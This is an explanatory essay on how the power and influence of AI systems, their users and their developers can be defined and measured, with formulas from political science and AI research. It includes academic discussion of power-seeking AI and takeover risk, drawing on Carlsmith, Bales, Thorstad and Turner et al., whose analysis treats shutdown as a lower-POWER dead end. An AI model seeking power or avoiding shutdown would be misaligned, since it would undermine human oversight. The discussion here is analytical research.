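# Power and influence of AI-enabled actors: how capability and wealth become influence, and how to measure it

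## What power, influence and resources mean

An AI-enabled actor is an AI system that acts with some autonomy, a person or organisation that uses AI, or a developer that supplies AI to others. Studying the power of these actors means asking how far they can change what other people decide, and what gives them that ability. Sociologists, political scientists and philosophers developed most of the vocabulary before it was applied to software, and they still disagree about what "power" means. People use the word even more loosely in everyday talk about AI. They call a model "powerful" when it scores well on tests and its developer "powerful" when it has a lot of money, without checking whether anyone acted differently as a result.

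In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, set up a small experimental market in which AI agents (programs that act on a person's behalf) bought and sold employees' belongings. The company ran the market several times in parallel and varied the model behind some of the agents. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the same buyer paid $38 for an employee's broken folding bike when the weaker model sold it and $65 when the stronger model did, both in simulated sales.

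Suppose two sellers have identical bikes but use different models, and the second seller gets $27 more. She has the better tool, and the buyer agreed to pay more than he otherwise would have. But one sale doesn't show whether she is more powerful than the first seller, because it doesn't show whether she could do it again next week with a buyer who would rather walk away.

### Capability, resources, influence and power

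Capability is what a system can do on tasks, whether or not anyone lets it act or listens to it. A model that negotiates very well in a test, but has no goods to sell and no permission to close a deal, has capability without power, influence or resources.

Resources are what an actor can draw on to affect others, such as money, computing power, access, authority and trust. In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl called them the base of an actor's power and described this base as inert, meaning that it doesn't change anyone else's behaviour until somebody uses it. For example, a seller with the best available model and plenty of money has no influence if they never post a listing.

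Influence is the change that an actor's act makes in what others believe, choose or do, compared with the counterfactual, which is what they would have believed, chosen or done without that act. In the bike case, we can learn little about influence from the $65 alone, and we have to compare it with the $38 to see what the stronger model changed.

Power is the standing ability to exert influence or secure outcomes, including against resistance, whether or not the actor uses it. Influence can occur without power. Suppose a seller's agent happens to mention that a bike is green, and the buyer, who loves green, adds ten dollars to the offer. The remark raised the price, but neither the seller nor the agent could repeat the effect on purpose. Domhoff's *Basics of Studying Power* quotes the sociologist Dennis Wrong, who defined power as a capacity to produce "intended and foreseen" effects on others.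 Wrong added those words to exclude accidental success. Power can also exist before it has produced any influence. For example, a firm's only supplier may be able to double its prices but never do so.

Resources are also different from power, as Domhoff insists. He treats great wealth as a visible sign that a group has power, and he notes that people in leadership positions sometimes have formal authority but no real power. Older texts don't always separate these terms. Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably when it suited him, and much of what he called power is influence in the sense above.

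### Three definitions

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. This definition treats power as an ability and focuses on cases where the other side objects. For example, Anthropic published a negotiation over a bike in which the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent countered with $55, and they settled at $65, so the seller carried out part of her will despite mild resistance.

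Weber himself saw that the main weakness of his concept is its extreme breadth. Any quality of a person and any combination of circumstances might put someone in a position to impose his will, so saying only that somebody has power in this sense conveys very little. The wording can also be misread to mean that power exists only when someone resists. The translation that Domhoff quotes, "even against the resistance of others", makes it clearer that power also exists when nobody resists. The word "will" creates a harder problem when the definition is applied to AI. A recommendation algorithm may shift what millions of people buy as a side effect that nobody at the company wanted or noticed, and it is unclear whose will that carries out.

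Dahl's definition handles side effects better because his measure of power does not depend on what the actor intends. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This fits the case of the buyer who pays $65 for a $38 bike. In Dahl's own example, a man on a street corner "commands" all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left when it would normally go straight does have power over the drivers.

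What does this leave out? It needs a B, for a start, so it has no place for what an actor can do alone. It also directs attention to decisions that people actually face, and away from those that never come up. And Dahl limited his actors to human beings and human groups such as offices and governments, which means that anyone who applies the definition to an AI system is extending it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) has a further complaint, that Weber and Dahl both define power by its actual exercise. That seems a little strong. Weber wrote of being "in a position to" act and Dahl of what A "can" get B to do.)

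The third definition comes from the debate about whether advanced AI systems might try to take control from people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses "power" to mean roughly the type of thing that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. Money is the obvious example, and Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adds technologies with many uses, such as computing and energy generation. This definition doesn't involve a second person, and in the terms set out above it is closer to a definition of resources. In the bike sale, the extra $27 is itself a little power by Carlsmith's definition, whereas by Dahl's it is evidence that the seller had some.

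An assessor can count such things before anyone uses them, but the count does not show whether other people will give way. Carlsmith also links power to capability, through tasks that grant significant power to whoever performs them at an advanced level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, political and military strategy, hacking and persuasion. But he concedes that the link can shift dramatically as society and technology change. For example, a model that is better at haggling may be worth less to a seller once every buyer has one too.

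Showing that a resource would be useful to an AI system does not show that the system will pursue it. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power helps with nearly any goal, it does not follow that nearly any agent will seek it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals at once and will not always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Carlsmith treats power-seeking as a separate premise that needs its own argument, so Thorstad's point limits what can be concluded from Carlsmith's definition more than it challenges the definition itself.

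### Power over and power to

Weber and Dahl were both describing *power over*, the ability to get others to act as they otherwise would not. *Power to* is the ability to do or achieve a wide range of things oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this second idea back to Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's power as their "present means" of obtaining some future good, which is close to Carlsmith's definition. It also cites the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who noted that the word "power" is related to the French and Latin verbs for "to be able".

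*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) applies the distinction to AI. Image generators give people with little artistic skill the power to make attractive pictures. This does not give them control over anyone, although professional artists may get fewer commissions. Lazar expects such gains to go mostly to people who are already well off, because they are more likely to have access.

A single transaction can involve both. The agents in Anthropic's market helped colleagues find trades that suited both parties, which added to what each could get done. The price of each trade determined how much of the gain each party kept. Domhoff draws a related distinction for groups between collective power, which is a group's capacity to achieve its common goals, and distributive power, which concerns who has power over whom.

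Some theorists regard "power over" as one kind of "power to", the ability to impose one's will, while others think the two concepts have little in common. An assessor doesn't need to settle this, because the two require different evidence either way. Testing an actor on its own can establish a good deal about its "power to", but establishing "power over" requires observing the people subject to it. "Power over" is not always bad for those people. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over others, one of several forms of disempowerment he distinguishes.

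### The parts of a power statement

Dahl thought the statement that the President has some power over Congress was true but not very useful. A fuller statement would give the base of the power, the means the President uses to exploit it, the scope (which responses he can affect) and the amount (how much he changes the likelihood of those responses). To compare actors, Dahl added the number of people who respond.

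| Part | Dahl's example: a US President | The bike seller with the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Patronage, the veto, standing with voters | The bike, the model, access to the market, the agent's permission to close a deal |
| Means | Promising a judgeship, threatening a veto | The listing, the asking price, counteroffers |
| Scope | What Congress does with a bill | What a buyer pays for one bike |
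| Amount | Change in the chance that Congress acts as he wishes | $65 instead of $38 |
| People affected | Members of Congress | One buyer |

Although the price was 70% higher, the right-hand column shows that the seller's power is modest, because its scope is one purchase and it affects one person. The entry for amount also has two limitations. First, Dahl measured amount as the difference between two probabilities, which a single pair of sales can't provide. Estimating them would require repeating the sale many times with each model and counting how often the buyer paid, say, $60 or more. Second, the entry compares the better model with a weaker agent, so it shows what the better model added but not how the seller would have done by haggling for herself.

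Lazar uses similar dimensions for AI: the degree of A's power over B, its scope across B's life, and its concentration, meaning how many people A has power over. In his example, an actor that can move each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent has very little power over any one of them but may still decide the election. That depends on the actor's reach, the number of people its attempts at influence actually get to.

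### Whose power it is

The bike sale involved all three kinds of AI-enabled actor: the agent that negotiated, the employee who used it, and Anthropic, the developer. The agent had the capability, but however well it bargained, the gain went to the employee it represented. Anthropic had promised each employee a $100 budget, to be paid out as a gift card after adding the value of what their agent sold and subtracting the value of what it bought in the one run that counted. The goods also belonged to the employees. In an ordinary business, the developer would take a share too, through the fees it charges for the model.

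In one partial exception, an employee told her agent that it could buy itself a gift for under five dollars, and it chose nineteen ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps them in the office on the model's behalf, but the model has no obvious way to use them.

Still, an actor can use a resource without owning it. The agents could commit their users' money, and they closed deals without asking anyone, since Anthropic allowed no human intervention once trading had begun. A system with a budget, passwords or its users' trust can use them for as long as people allow it. Anthropic, as the developer, could put someone at a disadvantage in the market without making any offers, because it chose which model each employee got in each run and told nobody until the end.

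Lazar offers a test for whether a system exercises power itself or serves as somebody's tool. He says that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A program that applies fixed rules fails the last condition, so the power belongs to whoever installed it. Lazar thinks ChatGPT and Claude are "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users, but they seem less clear by his own test. A developer can retrain or withdraw a chatbot but does not review each reply before the user reads it, and whether this amounts to effective control is disputed. The market agents are similarly unclear cases, because their users instruct them beforehand but do not supervise them while they trade.

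### Ways of changing what people do

Persuasion changes what people believe or want without changing their options. Bargaining uses conditional offers, such as a bike in exchange for $65. In coercion, one party threatens to make refusal worse for the other. Lazar illustrates the difference between persuasion and coercion with Alice, who wants her competitor Bob to reveal his firm's secrets. She is persuading Bob if she shows him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, but coercing him if she threatens to have his arm broken, because the threat removes his option of staying silent unharmed.

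Weber defines authority as the probability that certain people will obey a command because it is a command, whatever its content. It requires at least some voluntary submission. A monopolist that can dictate terms to its customers has economic power over them, but that alone doesn't give it authority. The same is true of an AI developer whose customers have no alternative. An AI scheduling system comes much closer to having authority if staff routinely follow its assignments because management has told them to.

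Agenda-setting means deciding which questions or options people are presented with. A search engine's ranking has this effect. So does an image generator that refuses certain requests, as Lazar notes, because the user can't choose a picture the developer has ruled out.

According to Bales's summary, the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that one way to exercise power is to influence people's preferences and beliefs so that they suit your own interests. This requires no threat or offer, because people who already want what suits you will do it unprompted. Lazar cites research in which people's beliefs changed when they wrote with the help of a politically opinionated language model.

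This kind of power fits none of the three definitions well. Weber defines power in terms of resistance, and here there is none. The influence may also require nothing that Carlsmith would list except a great many users. Dahl's comparison still applies in principle, but the influence has also changed B's own account of what B would otherwise have wanted, so that account is no longer much of a guide. An investigator would need to know what similar people who never used the system want.

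## Choosing a measure of influence

An assessor may need to know, for example, whether a system has changed what its users want, how often an investor's votes decide the outcome, how badly a supplier could hurt its customers, or how much an AI agent can do without anyone's help. Since the 1950s, political scientists, economists and computer scientists have written formulas for all of these, and most of them called the result "power". The formulas can rank the same actors in different orders, so it helps to decide which question to answer before choosing a formula.

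### The change in probability

Dahl's amount of power is the simplest of these measures. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way when A performs some act, and p₂ the probability that B responds in that way when A does not perform it. Then

M = p₁ − p₂

In one of Dahl's examples, the President appeals on national television for a tax increase. If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of passing the increase after the appeal and a 0.1 chance without it, M is 0.3. In another, a student called Jones has about a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. Dahl politely asks him to read it, and the chance doesn't change, so M is 0. Dahl then threatens to fail him unless he reads it, and the chance rises to 0.99, so M is 0.98.

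The two versions have the same professor, student and book, and differ only in the means. A value of M therefore describes a particular act. If a tester tries three ways of asking and the highest value is 0.2, that is a minimum for what the actor could achieve, because a fourth way might work better. According to Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, the social psychologist Dorwin Cartwright accounted for this by defining an actor's power as the strength of the strongest act available to it.

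M ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, A always gets B to do something B would never have done otherwise. At 0, B's response is statistically independent of what A does. Below 0, A's action makes B's response less likely, which Dahl called negative power. He imagines asking his son to stay home on Saturday morning and mow the lawn. The son would otherwise have stayed home, but the request makes him go swimming, so M is 0 − 1 = −1.

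This can still be called power because, as Riker points out, a father who has noticed the pattern can exploit it by ordering his son to go swimming. The trick presumably stops working once the son notices the pattern too. The minus sign also matters to anyone paying for influence. If a company's AI-written letters make officials less likely to support its position, the letters have influence, but the company would have done better to send nothing.

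### Estimating M with an experiment

Dahl avoided calling power a kind of cause because he wanted to stay out of the philosophical problems that would follow. He still needed the conditions for p₁ and p₂ to differ only in A's act, and in the Jones example he assumed that nothing else relevant had changed. Outside a thought experiment, nobody can observe the same Senate on the same day both with and without a presidential appeal.

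A randomised experiment avoids this problem by comparing two groups of people. Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people and picks half of them at random to read an AI-written appeal for a charity. Of the 1,000 who read it, 400 donate, and of the other 1,000, 100 donate. Because chance alone decided who read the appeal, the two groups would have donated at about the same rate if nobody had read it. The difference between their rates, 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, estimates Dahl's M for that appeal and that response. Experimenters call the same quantity an average treatment effect and would report it as 30 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±3.6 points.

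The experiment's estimate of the average effect can be near 0 even if the appeal changed everyone's chance of donating. This would happen if the appeal raised that chance by 0.3 for half the people and lowered it by 0.3 for the other half. The researcher could discover this only by comparing subgroups that responded differently.

The estimate also depends on what the second group receives. A chatbot may persuade far better than no message but no better than a leaflet, so the two comparisons give different values of M. Many persuasion experiments also record attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100, so they estimate a difference between two means rather than two probabilities. The comparison works the same way, but a three-point shift on such a scale does not mean that 3% of people changed their minds.

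Without random assignment, researchers can easily mistake agreement for power. Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what each senator had done before a vote, so they inferred it from his own vote. Because every recorded vote is for or against, they also couldn't see what happened when a senator did nothing. Dahl partly solved this second problem by adding the effect of working for a bill to the effect of working against it, which cancels out the case of doing nothing. The result is the chance that the Senate passes a bill when the senator works for it, minus the chance that it passes when he works against it.

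But a senator who never takes a position in advance and always correctly guesses how the majority will vote gets the top score, although the Senate has power over him. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. His variant was about Senator Hoey, who ranked high alongside the very influential Senator George. If Hoey had followed George every time (Dahl had no evidence that he did), he would have scored as high as George without influencing anybody.

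An AI system can also be a chameleon. Suppose a manager accepts 95% of an AI assistant's suggestions. That figure is p₁, and it could be high just because the assistant is good at predicting what she would have chosen anyway. To estimate p₂, her employer could withhold the suggestions for a random sample of decisions and record how often her choice matches the withheld suggestion. If it matches 90% of the time, M is only 0.05.

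Dahl worried that the data his definition of power needs would hardly ever exist. That is less of a problem for software than for senators, because an experimenter can switch software off for half its users.

Dahl also required the act to come before the response. He describes a corporation whose president announces new policies, and his top officials immediately comply. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had proposed every policy to the president. An AI assistant that drafts the options a manager later announces as her own may be in the same position as the head of sales, and a record of who first proposed what would show whether it is.

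### Why M does not give a single score

Dahl looked for a valid way to combine scope, the number of people and the change in probability into a single score, and concluded that there was none.

Dahl compares his own power with that of the New Haven police. He can get each of ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon exam, with a probability close to one, when they would rather leave for New York. The police can stop about half of the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. Multiplying the number of people by the change in probability gives a score for each, but the comparison depends on how much sitting an exam counts relative to moving a car, which the data don't show. If the two count equally and 200 students park there, the police score 100 and Dahl scores 10. If an exam counts as much as 20 parked cars, Dahl scores 200 and beats the police.

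Adding up the people influenced is no easier, because getting 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education is not the same as getting 49 senators to support it. There is also no obvious way to compare scopes. Dahl imagines that he can get his son to bathe every evening and brush his teeth, while his neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. Dahl controls two responses and his neighbour controls one, but it is far from clear that Dahl has more power.

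He proposed ranking actors only when the actors, their means, the people they affect and the responses are all comparable, and he held that what counts as comparable depends on the purpose of the research. If two chatbots urge similar groups of people to do the same thing, the one with the larger M is more powerful in that respect. If a chatbot changes each voter's chance of voting by 0.02 and a lobbyist changes the chance that one committee chair backs a bill by 0.3, an assessor should report the two results separately. The assessor can multiply 0.02 by a million voters to get an expected change of 20,000 votes, but this gives no way to convert votes into a committee chair's support.

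The same argument counts against general lists of the most influential people or companies. Dahl criticised a study in which the author asked leaders in a Southern city which ten people, from a list of forty, they would choose to decide a project that needed broad acceptance. The author inferred a pyramid with a few leaders at the top, but hadn't distinguished between taxes, schools and attracting new industry, so nobody could tell whether the same few people dominated every issue.

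### Counting decisive votes

In a body that decides by voting, a natural question is who can determine the result. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed an index for this in 1954. Imagine the voters joining a coalition one at a time. The voter whose votes bring the coalition up to the winning total is the pivot. The power of voter i is

P(i) = m(i) / n!

where n! is the number of different orders in which n voters can join and m(i) is the number of those orders in which i is the pivot.

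Riker gives the example of a body in which A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a majority needs 51. The three members can be ordered in six ways.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivot |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is the pivot in four of the six orders, so its power is 2/3. B and C are each the pivot once and have 1/6 each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power, because B and C together fall one vote short and A can win with either of them. If these were shareholdings in an AI company, the investor with 49% would have no more say in a simple majority vote than the one with 1%. If the threshold rises from 51 to 52, A and C can no longer win together, so C's power drops to zero and B's triples to 1/2, equal to A's, although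 nobody's votes have changed.

This is a good reason not to infer power directly from resources. Similar caution applies to market concentration indices, which are calculated from shares of sales.

Shapley and Shubik's index treats every order as equally likely, which is unrealistic if, say, A and C have refused to work together for years. The numbers also depend on what an index counts. Riker's own index counts how often a voter belongs to the winning coalition as it forms, not just how often it joins last. For the same votes, it gives 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. Shapley and Shubik's index also applies only where votes alone determine the result. Riker admired its approach but found it too limited to committee-like situations to serve as a general definition.

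The averaging idea behind it applies more widely. In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) adapt Shapley's method to teams of artificial agents. They average over the orders in which the agents' actions could take effect, and measure how much each agent's action changes its teammates' decisions, for instance by making them more certain what to do next.

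### Payoffs and costs

An actor may also matter because of what it could do to someone's income or welfare. The sociologist Georg Karlsson defined the power of i over j as the highest payoff that i can bring about for j minus the lowest:

p(i, j) = u(j, max) − u(j, min)

Here j responds as well as it can to whatever i does, and third parties don't intervene. For example, suppose a business has built its product on one developer's AI model. On the best terms the developer could offer, the business makes $100,000 a year. If the developer cuts it off, the business moves to a rival's model and makes $30,000. The developer's power over the business is therefore $70,000. If there were no rival and the business would make nothing, the developer's power would be $100,000, so having an alternative reduces the developer's power. Karlsson also defined relative power, which is i's power over j minus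 j's power over i. If the business can change the developer's profit by only $5,000, the developer's relative power is $65,000.

Money is a convenient unit here, though losing $70,000 would ruin one business and barely affect another. Karlsson's formula also leaves out what an actor would lose by harming the other party, as Wittman (1976) observes in *Various Concepts of Power*. Under this formula, a developer that would lose a million dollars by cutting off a customer has the same power as one that would lose nothing.

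The economist John Harsanyi argues in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* (1962) that an adequate measure of A's power over B must include the change in B's behaviour, what it costs A to acquire or use the power, and what it costs B to refuse. He calls A's costs the costs of A's power, and B's costs of refusing the strength of that power.

The wealth of both parties matters. Suppose two companies want suppliers to give their orders priority. One has $100,000 to spend as it likes and the other has $100 million. Each offers a supplier $50,000, which raises the chance of agreement from 0.1 to 0.4, so M is 0.3 for both. A supplier that refuses either offer gives up the same $50,000. But the first company can afford only two such deals, each using half of what it could have spent on something else, while the second can afford 2,000. A rich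 supplier can also turn down $50,000 more easily than one that is struggling to pay its staff.

Harsanyi proposed a different measure, based on game theory, for cases where each side can put pressure on the other. All these measures require knowing the costs, and companies tend not to disclose how much a refusal would hurt them. Wittman adds that someone can change an outcome without changing anyone else's behaviour, and that Harsanyi's approach would not count this as greater power. For example, a firm that replaces its suppliers with its own AI system has changed its position considerably without needing their agreement.

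In *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, Görlach and Motz (2023) measure a player's influence by how much the outcome of bargaining changes when that player's preferences change. Suppose two directors have to agree on a budget for safety testing. If the first director's preferred budget rises by $10 million, the agreed budget rises by $7 million, while the same change in the second director's preference raises it by $3 million. The first director has more influence, even if the original budget was exactly halfway between the two preferred budgets. Görlach and Motz show that, for two-player games, this is the only measure with a certain set of desirable properties.

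Researchers can rarely change an actor's preferences to see how the outcome changes. Görlach and Motz, who studied the institutions of the European Union, had to estimate a model of how those institutions bargain. The experiment is easier with AI agents, because a researcher can rewrite one agent's instructions and run the negotiation again.

### Measures for artificial agents

Computer scientists often work with simulated environments in which they can list every situation and every available action. This lets them calculate what an agent could do, instead of waiting to see what it does.

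Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put a number on "power to" with a measure that they write in capitals, as POWER. The agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a goal is a list of rewards, one for being in each state. For each goal, they calculate the largest total reward the agent could collect from where it stands, and then they average over many goals:

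POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from state s, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction at the front turns the total into something like an average per step, and E means the average over goals.

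Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent stuck forever in a dead end, such as a system that someone has permanently shut down, gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which is 2/3 on average. So its POWER is 2/3, compared with 1/2 in the dead end. With three states to choose from it would be 3/4, and with nine it would be 9/10, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

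The result depends on which goals are included in the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal considered is being in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, the state with more options has at least as much POWER for most ways of weighting the goals. This establishes a general tendency, but an assessor who wants to calculate POWER for a particular system still has to choose the goals.

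POWER also describes a single agent, and other people appear only as part of its environment. It can therefore show that the agent gained options but not whether someone else lost them. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos considers how to extend the measure to several agents.

*Empowerment* is an older measure that doesn't depend on the agent's goals. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the states that follow. Roughly, this is the most information, in bits, that the choice of action can carry about what happens next. If an agent has four buttons and each reliably produces a different result, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four buttons do the same thing, or if the result is random whichever one it presses, its empowerment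 is 0. The measure is attractive because nobody has to decide what the agent might want, but it therefore gives the same score to a choice of four indicator light colours as to a choice of four medical treatments. Heitzig and Potham add that empowerment is hard to compute.

They propose counting the goals that someone can effectively reach, given what the person knows, how well they make decisions and how others behave:

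W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that the person reaches goal g if they try, and Σ sums over all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so unreliable options count for less. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, has four possible goals with a probability of 1/2 each, and scores log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the choice of coin still determines which pair of outcomes is possible. Heitzig and Potham's metric seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by power, since the person tossing coins can't be sure of getting any particular outcome.

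The two researchers want AI systems to protect and increase human power, so they measure a human user's power. In a later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) keep almost the same formula but derive its form from axioms. One axiom is that adding an unreachable goal should not change anyone's score, and another is that scores should add up when someone faces two unrelated sets of choices. V(g) becomes a discounted probability, so goals reached later count for less.

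In both versions, extra options can reduce the power of a person who makes mistakes. Suppose a user is eleven times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. They pick the right one 55% of the time from a menu of ten and 10% of the time from a menu of a hundred. With ζ = 2 and ignoring delays, the menu of ten gives log₂(10 × 0.55²), or about 1.6 bits, and the menu of a hundred gives log₂(100 × 0.1²) = 0 bits. Empowerment, by contrast, is higher for the menu of a hundred, at 6.6 bits compared with 3.3 for the menu of ten.

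Heitzig and Potham also do something that Dahl thought had no valid general method, and combine several people's power into one number. They use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is one person's power in bits and ξ sets how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give P = 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other rises to 10, P falls slightly below 0, even though the total has gone from 2 bits to 10. Dahl's objection survives this. Heitzig and Potham get a single scale by choosing how much one person's loss should weigh against another's gain, and they say openly that ξ is a normative parameter.

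The 2026 paper's one remark on wealth is that if someone can pay others to make independent choices in their favour, their power in bits plausibly grows in proportion to their money. At $100 per yes-or-no decision, $1,000 buys ten decisions, or 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham's metric mainly measures "power to", and beyond this remark they did not investigate how one person can affect what others are able to achieve. They leave tests of the whole approach to a companion paper.

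*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) proposes *1-step adversarial power* as a measure of one artificial agent's power over another. Agent j's power over agent i is the total reward i expects if everyone behaves as usual, minus the total i would expect if j made the single most harmful move available and then went back to normal. In the paper's Attack-Defense game, two players who both choose X get 3 points each. If the other player switches to Z, a player who chose X gets 0, so the other player's power is 3. A player who chooses Y gets 2 points whatever the other does, so the other player's power is 0. Choosing Y therefore gives up one point to avoid the risk of losing three. A company that pays to keep a second AI supplier on standby makes a similar trade.

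This measure compares the other player's moves with each other. Strangely, this means the other player counts as having no power over you if you lose ten points whatever they do. The measure also covers only one step, so if it takes two hostile moves in a row to do any damage, it is zero at the start. Li and Dennis wanted a practical measure for training agents, and they don't claim to have found the best definition of power.

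### Where the measures disagree

Riker compared five formal definitions of power or influence from the social sciences and found "at least four distinct meanings". He thought Dahl's and Cartwright's could probably be made equivalent. The others were Shapley and Shubik's, Karlsson's, and the political scientist James March's. Under March's definition, an actor has more influence the more it can narrow the range of possible outcomes.

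The definitions differ even on whether anyone has power. Riker imagines three people who have equal chances of affecting an outcome and no chance of influencing each other, such as three strangers voting by secret ballot. Shapley and Shubik's index gives each of them 1/3, while Dahl's M and Karlsson's payoff range are 0 for every pair. Riker explains that Shapley and Shubik measure control over outcomes, and some outcome always occurs, so the shares always add up to one and a voter can lose power only if another gains it. Dahl and Karlsson measure how much people can affect each other, which can be zero for everyone.

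He traced this to two ideas of cause. In the first, a cause is a recipe, something a person can do to bring about a result. In the second, it is the full set of conditions that were necessary and sufficient for the result. Someone asking whether a chatbot could change a voter's mind needs only the recipe, but someone explaining why a law passed needs the full set of conditions.

Rankings can also reverse from one measure to another. Riker notes that the ability to punish people may lead them to form a coalition against the punisher, so that power in Karlsson's sense goes up as power in March's sense goes down. The same can happen with Karlsson's and Dahl's measures. Suppose developers A and B both supply AI models to one business, and each threatens to penalize it unless it signs a public letter against a proposed regulation. A threatens to cut the business off, which would be very damaging,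 but A would lose $500,000 in revenue, and the business doesn't believe the threat. B threatens to end a small discount, which would cost B nothing.

| | Payoff range | Chance of signing without and with the threat | M | Cost of carrying out the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $70,000 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0 | $500,000 |
| Developer B | $10,000 | 0.30 and 0.50 | 0.20 | $0 |

A is seven times as powerful as B by Karlsson's definition but has no power here by Dahl's. Harsanyi's costs explain the difference, since A could do more harm but can't afford to. An assessor should record both figures, because if A finds other customers to replace the lost revenue, its threat becomes believable and M could rise suddenly, even though the payoff range hasn't changed.

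Wittman argued that several seemingly unrelated approaches to power are equivalent. But he didn't present this as a refutation of Riker, and he mentions games in which ranking players by their ability to harm each other gives a different order from one of the other approaches.

Riker's first impulse was to banish the word "power", but he settled for asking people who define it to state the kind of cause their definition relies on. Dahl had already considered a similar proposal from an imaginary critic, who wanted to replace the concept with labels such as "Power 1" and "Power 2". He replied that a formal definition is useful even when researchers can't get the data for it, because it shows them what is wrong with the measure they are using instead. For example, only someone who knows that M requires a p₂ can see the chameleon problem in the Senate ranking.

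The right measure depends on the question the assessor is asking, and the available data often determine whether that question can be answered.

| Question | Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does this act change what people do? | M = p₁ − p₂ | Response rates with and without the act, ideally after random assignment |
| Whose votes can decide the result? | Shapley–Shubik index | Each voter's votes and the winning threshold |
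| How much could A help or hurt B? | Karlsson's payoff range | B's payoff under A's best and worst treatment, including B's alternatives |
| Can A afford to influence B, and can B afford to refuse? | M with both sides' costs added | M, what A gives up by acting, and what B loses by refusing |
| Whose wishes does a negotiated outcome follow? | Change in the outcome when one party's preferences change | Repeated negotiations with altered preferences, or an estimated model |
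| How well could an agent pursue many different goals? | POWER | A model of the environment and a weighting of goals |
| How far do an agent's actions determine what happens next? | Empowerment | The probability of each later state after each action |
| How many goals can a person reliably reach? | Goal-attainment metric in bits | A list of possible goals, and a model of the environment and of how people behave |
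| How much damage could one hostile move do? | 1-step adversarial power | Expected reward under normal behaviour and after the other agent's worst single move |

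## How capability turns into wealth and authority

The measures above show what an actor can do with its resources, but not how it got them. An AI system that writes good software does not own the software, and a company with record sales may already have promised the money to its suppliers. To find out whether capability is turning into power, an assessor has to check whether the system does useful work, whether somebody pays for it, who owns the income, how much of it remains after costs and commitments, and whether the owner can use the remainder to get other people to follow instructions.

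Any of these steps can fail. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although people like him helped Britain grow powerful. Trevithick had the capability and did the useful work but got very little of the wealth.

| Step | What to check | What can break it |
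|---|---|---|
| From capability to useful work | Results on the real task, with the tools and access the system will actually have | Mistakes that build up over long jobs, no permission to act, customers who exploit the system |
| From useful work to income | What customers pay, and whether they keep paying | Rivals who sell the same thing for less, too little demand |
| From income to ownership | Whose name is on the bank account, the contracts and the shares | An agent's earnings go to its user or developer |
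| From ownership to discretionary resources | Cash, minus running costs and sums already promised | Losses, debts, contracts that the company can't cancel |
| From resources to authority | Who follows the actor's instructions, and who can overrule it | Laws, owners who take the authority back, people who refuse |

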